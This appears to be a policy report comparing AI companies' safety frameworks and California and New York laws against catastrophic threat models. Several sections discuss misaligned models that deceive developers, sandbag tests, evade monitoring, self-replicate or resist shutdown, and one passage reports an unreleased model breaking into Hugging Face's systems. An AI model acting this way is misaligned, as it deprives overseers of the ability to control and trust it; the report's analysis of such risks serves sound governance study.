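# Serious AI threat models that no industry commitment covers

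## What does it mean for a commitment to cover a threat?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable today, publish promises about how they will keep those models from causing a catastrophe. The best-known promises concern weapons, such as a promise to add extra protections before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these promises in writing law. Researchers have meanwhile described other ways in which AI could do severe harm. A company might secretly use a powerful model internally. AI agents might cooperate against the people they work for. Thieves might copy a model and remove its safeguards, a small group might use AI to seize a state, or people might gradually lose control of the economy and government as AI takes over their work. Determining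 whether any promise or law covers these threats requires clear definitions of "threat", "commitment" and "cover".

### Threat models and lists of harms

A threat model describes a path by which AI could cause severe harm, specifying who or what acts, by what means and with what result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls these "plausible pathways" in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of twelve companies' policies. AI companies borrowed the practice from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two approaches in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Analysts may begin with a catastrophe, such as a released pathogen or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out what a model would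 have to contribute. Or they may begin with a model's abilities and project where those could lead. Effective threat modelling usually does both.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes threat modelling, which maps how a risk may come about, from a taxonomy, which lists categories and examples. "Biological weapons" is an entry in a taxonomy. Under that heading, Meta's framework has a threat model in which small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory work consistently, and known weapons spread to people who could not have made them before. Researchers can test this threat model by checking whether an AI model enables such people to do the work, and they can see where to interrupt the process.

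When a commitment names only a category of threat, it is also easy to overlook the paths that the company has left out. A commitment to guard against amateurs asking a chatbot for help does not cover an employee with an unrestricted version of the model, or a thief running a stolen copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, repeats an earlier warning that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness.

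### How the promises arose and what makes them bind

Most of the commitments are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its first version that December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more later joined them. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

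A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards if tests show a model has reached them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", when it could make extreme harm possible if released without further protection. The second is the set of criteria the company uses to judge whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk low enough to go ahead. Neither threshold has to be a number. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate such a figure, so frameworks use ability as a proxy for risk.

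A company can rewrite its own framework, and it keeps to it mainly to protect its reputation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that paused alone could leave the lead to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. The change still concerned them, because deploying a model in breach of the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Some people lost trust in the company's other promises.

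Joint pledges add peer pressure because companies that sign together can see who has fallen behind, but the pressure seems moderate. By METR's count, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a framework nineteen months after the summit. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept them unevenly.

A statute creates a legal duty backed by penalties, and the word "commitment" is better kept for what companies promise voluntarily, though the two overlap. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which lets the state enforce a company's own promise. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both regimes. It sets a much lower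 bar for severe risk than the company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Four tests of coverage

Commitments can cover a threat to different degrees, and a company can mention a threat prominently while promising very little about it. The four tests below distinguish these degrees. They were created for this reference and don't come from any law, standard or company policy.

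1. Named. The text identifies the threat, with enough of its mechanism for a reader to recognise it. A broad heading such as "misuse" passes only in part.
2. Assessed. The company must find out, by testing or analysis, how close its models or its own conduct come to making the threat real. A plan to research the subject some day falls short.
3. Acted on. A stated finding leads to a stated action, such as tighter security, a delayed release or a halt to training. "Appropriate measures" falls short, because nobody could tell afterwards whether the company had broken its word.
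4. Checked. Someone outside the company, with access to more than its public statements, can establish whether the assessment and the action took place.

These four tests assess what companies have promised, so they measure safety only indirectly. A company might guard well against a threat it has never mentioned in public, or pass all four tests with safeguards that fail when they are needed.

### The best case: help with biological weapons

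Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared, all except Cohere's, name biological weapons or the wider group of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several are much more specific. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, identifies the actor, the means and the result. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" capability if it lets an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of agents on the US disease-control agency's list.

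Assessment is also routine, though the measurements are weaker than the definitions. The most direct method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with, for example, only the internet. Nobody can lawfully run one on a real weapon, so researchers substitute harmless procedures that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report one study in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on such tasks. Earlier studies, which used small samples and older models, found little or no effect. Results on written tests are more dramatic. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is uncertain how much of that carries over to laboratory work, where a person also has to obtain materials and equipment.

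The promised actions are specific, and companies have taken them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model found to be "High" must meet set standards of security and protection against misuse before outside release. If a model is found to be "Critical", the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "High" and activated the matching safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, and an early-warning alert at Google DeepMind led to extra safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. OpenAI and Anthropic acted without definitive proof that their models had reached the relevant thresholds, because they could not rule it out.

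At higher capability levels, the commitment covers less of the threat. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could stand in for the scarce specialists needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt defences that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to beat. That probably means security near level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, which is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic's own plan is to provide protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extend them to more uses, and make policy recommendations to governments. Anthropic has therefore published its estimate of what safety would take but declined to promise it unilaterally.

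Some policies also contain a competitor clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer has released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

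Outside checking is the weakest part. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks. Companies report the results of biological tests in varying detail or withhold them. They have a good reason for secrecy here, since a full account of what a model can do might help an attacker. A trusted reviewer with confidential access would avoid that problem. Anthropic's policy provides for such a reviewer but makes the review compulsory only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing a biological threshold does not make a review compulsory, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the policy, can request one. Roughly once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether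 its conclusions about risk are right.

Even the best covered threat is only partly covered, because a framework governs only the models of the company that wrote it. However well that company behaves, the same threat can arise in another way. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public.

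### Which threat models belong in the comparison

This report includes only threat models that meet three conditions. Proponents must have published the threat model with a stated mechanism, so that readers can compare a commitment with it step by step. The result must be severe. And identifiable researchers must argue for it, so that critics have someone to answer. Likelihood is not a condition, because experts disagree about it too widely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly accepts that a risk can be credible and worth including even if it is unlikely to occur.

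The *International AI Safety Report* gives a fair idea of the range of threats that experts recognise. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to job losses and the erosion of people's capacity to make their own decisions. It reports that experts disagree about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The report treats collusion between AI agents as a concern with little empirical evidence so far. It also describes how an individual or small group might tamper with a model during development to gain covert influence over what it does, and notes that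 other researchers expect ordinary security to prevent this. Inclusion in the report therefore shows only that serious people have raised a threat.

### Why the frameworks are narrow

Companies say they deliberately limited which risks their frameworks cover. The Frontier Model Forum considers a risk suitable for a safety framework if AI adds something that existing tools do not, the harm would be large, a credible path leads to it, and the effects could be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI applies five similar criteria, including that it can measure the capability. Limiting coverage is sensible, because halting development is drastic, and a policy that threatened to do so over every harm would soon lose credibility. The companies also say they address other harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI points to wider safety measures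 for harms below its "severe" threshold.

Critics reply that such criteria can exclude a threat for reasons unrelated to its severity. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that cannot be seen in a model's performance alone. Their example is fundamental rights, and they do not say that the frameworks omit the worst outcomes, but their argument extends to some of those. A slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state could be as irreversible as a pandemic and still fail OpenAI's criteria, because no test of a single model would reveal it. It is also not obvious which other policy would cover it. A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a company's products, but in some of these threat models the danger comes from the company's own leadership or from no one in particular.

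## Which risks do companies' own frameworks cover?

Most company frameworks cover the same few risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. The companies differ more in what they promise to do once a model becomes dangerous.

The table compares eight documents. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July, as current. OpenAI has two rows, one for its Frontier Governance Framework and one for its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. The other rows use texts from 2025, some of which the companies may have revised since. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

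| Framework | Risks with a threshold | Risks named without a firm threshold | What a crossed threshold triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None | The company's own plan for that threshold, ranging from safeguards to published reports |
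| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons | High: security controls and, for weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control (partly exploratory) | Harmful manipulation | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
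| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research | Misalignment (exploratory) | Review of the case for safety before release |
| Meta (February 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None | High: no release. Critical: a stop to development |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | None | Safeguards before deployment, and a pause if they are not enough |
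| Amazon (February 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | None | No deployment without suitable safeguards |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | None | Release only if test scores stay within set limits |

None of these documents has a separate category for collusion between AI agents, people using AI to seize power, or a gradual loss of human influence. Companies treat model theft as a question of security controls.

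### Two ways to write a threshold

For each threshold, OpenAI sets a requirement, while Anthropic gives its own plan and separate recommendations for the industry. The recommendations mostly describe an argument that a developer should be able to make, such as a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, but it concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

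Much of the plan depends on two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other work, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must cover each threat model in the policy, state whether it thinks it has crossed the thresholds, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund think the new publications make the company more transparent, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that rivals will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

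Specific rules can make lapses easier to identify. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It is harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise to publish a candid analysis, because even a weak analysis can appear to meet it.

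### Weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher threshold, revised in May 2026, concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The assumed attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

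Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, although its 2025 versions included them under the wider CBRN heading. OpenAI lists them only as a subject for research. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study the threat because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, but they leave governments to do most of the assessment.

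The two companies differ sharply on cyberattacks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber misuse. Each of its Risk Reports must cover at least four threat models, and the company can add cyberattacks to these, but its policy includes no planned safeguard for a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The threshold for automated research addresses cyberattacks indirectly. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which could include harm from a cyberattack. But this is advice to the industry, and it applies only to much more advanced models.

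OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must apply strong security controls to such a model, protect against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. As with biological weapons, OpenAI must halt development if a model is "Critical".

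OpenAI had to apply that rule in August 2026. After tests of Astra, a model then in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it designated Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also suspended many tasks involving Astra until they met a stricter security standard, but continued some Astra training and testing that already met it. A separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, also contributed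 to these decisions.

Whether this fulfilled the promise depends on how one reads it. The halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so it could end once the company writes the standard down. But another passage requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, which suggests they must also be in place. Under either reading, the company decides what is adequate. Still, OpenAI reported that the threshold caused great cost and delays to its research.

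OpenAI also began to revise the framework at this point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it did so because its models were approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. It was still using the existing framework when it classified Astra two weeks later. A revision could well strengthen the rules, since the changes OpenAI had already made were stricter than its earlier practice. But a company that changes a threshold just as its models reach it has an obvious conflict of interest.

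### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research worries developers because it could make every other danger arrive faster than people can prepare for it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it is as useful as giving each of the company's researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Crossing this threshold triggers only security controls. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is compressing the step from its o1 model to its o3 model into four weeks. Here too, crossing the "Critical" threshold means a halt.

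Anthropic also has two alternative tests. Models meet the first if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires that AI abilities improve twice as fast, and that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and seems likely to cause further acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

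Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then rises by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since they also need computing power and time for experiments.

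In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress steady as other sources of progress ran out. The company is concerned with the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and reasons that steady progress gives little sign of one. This is consistent with the threat model, but it means AI could do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, even though its staff might already understand much less of the work.

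Anthropic's threshold requires a smaller acceleration than OpenAI's, roughly twofold rather than fivefold, although the baselines differ. Reaching it also has milder consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems will search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review. Its plan for this threshold does not include a halt, and its policy requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors.

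These provisions became relevant within months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

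Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's progress. The distinction may matter for external review, because the rule that can make it compulsory refers to a *model* that crosses the threshold. The policy does not make clear whether a finding about future models counts. METR's review shows that Anthropic will accept outside scrutiny before it has declared the threshold crossed, but this access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it.

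On 30 November Anthropic went further than its plan for the threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Since April its policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes, which would include independent evaluators working inside companies and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until they are in Anthropic's policy, its leaders can reverse them without amending the policy.

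### Models that work against their developers

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold for this risk is unusual because it depends on both how people use a model and what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to act independently and deceive. Such a system might plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or corrupt the evidence about their safety.

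Anthropic mainly plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that a severe flaw running through all their behaviour would probably have come to light, and that monitoring and other barriers would be likely to limit the damage if these judgements were wrong. It also says this argument could fail if the models are better at concealment than Anthropic believes, or if they recognise tests more often and behave differently in them. The three claims are not fully independent, because a model good at concealment could defeat both the tests of its character and the monitoring.

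Anthropic had already found its earlier tests inadequate. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold that would have required a formal case about misalignment, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The promise made the assessment routine but did not specify what Anthropic would do about a worrying result.

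OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no separate threshold for misalignment. It places several related abilities in "research categories", which OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but which do not meet its criteria for closer tracking. These include acting over long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. OpenAI lists potential responses, such as requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is already "High" or "Critical" in a tracked category. A deceptive model that was below "High" in biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger that report.

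OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the threat more explicitly, with three tiers for loss of control. At the lowest tier, a model may deceive people in narrow situations when strongly prompted. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade many kinds of detection and insert hidden software flaws that survive expert review. At the highest, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring it cannot reliably rule out that it is evading their control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it attaches no fixed action to any of them. Its general rule is not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which OpenAI sets.

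Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for self-replication, although its first policy had one for models able to copy themselves, obtain resources and adapt. In October 2024 the company reduced that threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had decided that the level of ability it had in mind did not call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists self-replication as a research category, which it could turn into a tracked category. Neither company has therefore said what it would do if it found that a model could survive and spread on its own but had crossed no other threshold.

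In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover scenarios in which a model interferes with people's ability to direct, change or shut it down. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that had reached the framework's advanced capability levels for AI research. The company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which seems true of the whole field.

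### Manipulation

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. It covers models persuasive enough to cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

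The risk returned in OpenAI's document for regulators, which includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. OpenAI still sets no threshold for it, because the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before. Monitoring is a reasonable approach to influence operations, where the harm depends on who sends the messages and how widely. It is less helpful if the manipulator is the company itself or a government customer whose use the company has approved.

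### Other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI wrote shorter lists of risks. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but it committed the company to withholding a "High" risk model from release and to stopping development of a "Critical" one. Microsoft's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and the company promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon's covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

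In August 2025 xAI published unusually precise limits. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 requests in restricted areas such as weapons. To address the risk of loss of control, they should also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits have the advantage that outsiders could check them, but the honesty limit is a poor guide to safety. A model that lied in 40% of the test cases would pass, and the test provides little evidence about whether a model could evade human control.

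The eight Seoul signatories that METR found without a framework in December 2025 were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, had not published frameworks either. Several of these developers release models whose weights anyone can download. A framework would matter especially for them because they cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it.

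### Outside scores

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the process. In an early version of the results, the frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The researchers later revised the scores, so small differences between companies deserve little weight.

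The gaps they found matter more than the ranking. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify which abilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified. The last gap directly affects coverage, because a company that looks only for familiar dangers will keep publishing the same short list of risks.

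The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies on their frameworks as well as on areas such as current harms, governance and openness. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. The highest overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. The Summer 2026 edition covered nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

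Both exercises mainly assess what companies have written or disclosed, so they cannot establish whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, and a low score may reflect secrecy or carelessness. Total scores can also obscure omissions, because a company can earn points for clear lines of responsibility and lose only a few for ignoring a threat. Scores also go out of date quickly. The Summer 2026 index closed before Anthropic's July revision, before OpenAI first classified a model as "Critical", and before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

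## Which risks do laws and joint pledges cover?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover mostly the same dangers as the companies' frameworks: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU also covers manipulation and gives companies an open-ended duty to look for other risks. The laws mainly add enforcement, since a company that breaks its own published policy can now be fined. Joint pledges apply to more companies but specify few actions.

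### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", so what the law covers depends largely on how it defines that term.

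The bar is high, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI laws. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

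- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up from many small events. Suppose criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds worth $200,000 each. The total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The state's lawyers might argue that a coordinated campaign was one incident, because the Act's definitions don't include "incident". That argument would be much harder to make about a slow loss of human influence over the economy, which has no obvious beginning and may never cause countable deaths or damage.

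The clause on cyberattacks applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to attack hospitals and directed it at every step, the clause would not cover the attack, however many people died. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover that case, because a model can reach the framework's "High" threshold by removing bottlenecks that hold back human attackers. Legislators may not have intended the gap, since the Act's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that prompted it without mentioning whether a person is in charge.

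The same problem affects any threat model in which people do the harm and the AI model follows their instructions. Such cases tend to fall outside the definition because the model is doing what it was told, unless it helps with a weapon of mass destruction. The Act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form.

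OpenAI uses California's figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but mentions only "fatalities", while serious injuries also count under the Act. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI gives the figures as an example of severe harm.

### What a company must do under SB 53

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The company chooses its approach to each. The Act sets no capability threshold and does not specify what the company must do when a model crosses one. It requires the company to describe how it uses third parties, but does not require an independent audit.

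OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document California can hold it to. Its promise to halt development of a "Critical" model is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says goes beyond legal requirements in some respects. The duty to comply with a published framework therefore probably doesn't cover this promise, which is OpenAI's strongest. California might still have a case if OpenAI misled people about the promise, because the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

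A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement because it makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. Before the Act, outsiders had to compare versions of a policy to notice a change.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

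Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. Theft of model weights and loss of control, for example, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this even if no one has been hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

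The public will learn little from these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, though from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Outside checking under SB 53 therefore depends mostly on state officials and on employees who speak up. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the Act protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employers about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about breaches of the law. Its main protections are for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a problem in another team's work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

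The state Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and far less for the leading developers. A public finding that a company had broken its commitments would probably harm it more than the fine.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53 but now closely resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with SB 53's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

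The compromise replaced much of the bill with California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul's office announced that developers would have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

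The most important difference may be the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the New York Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. A department used to supervising banks could demand much more detailed evidence than a company would choose to publish. But its rules must stay within the statute, so they are unlikely to add kinds of risk that legislators left out.

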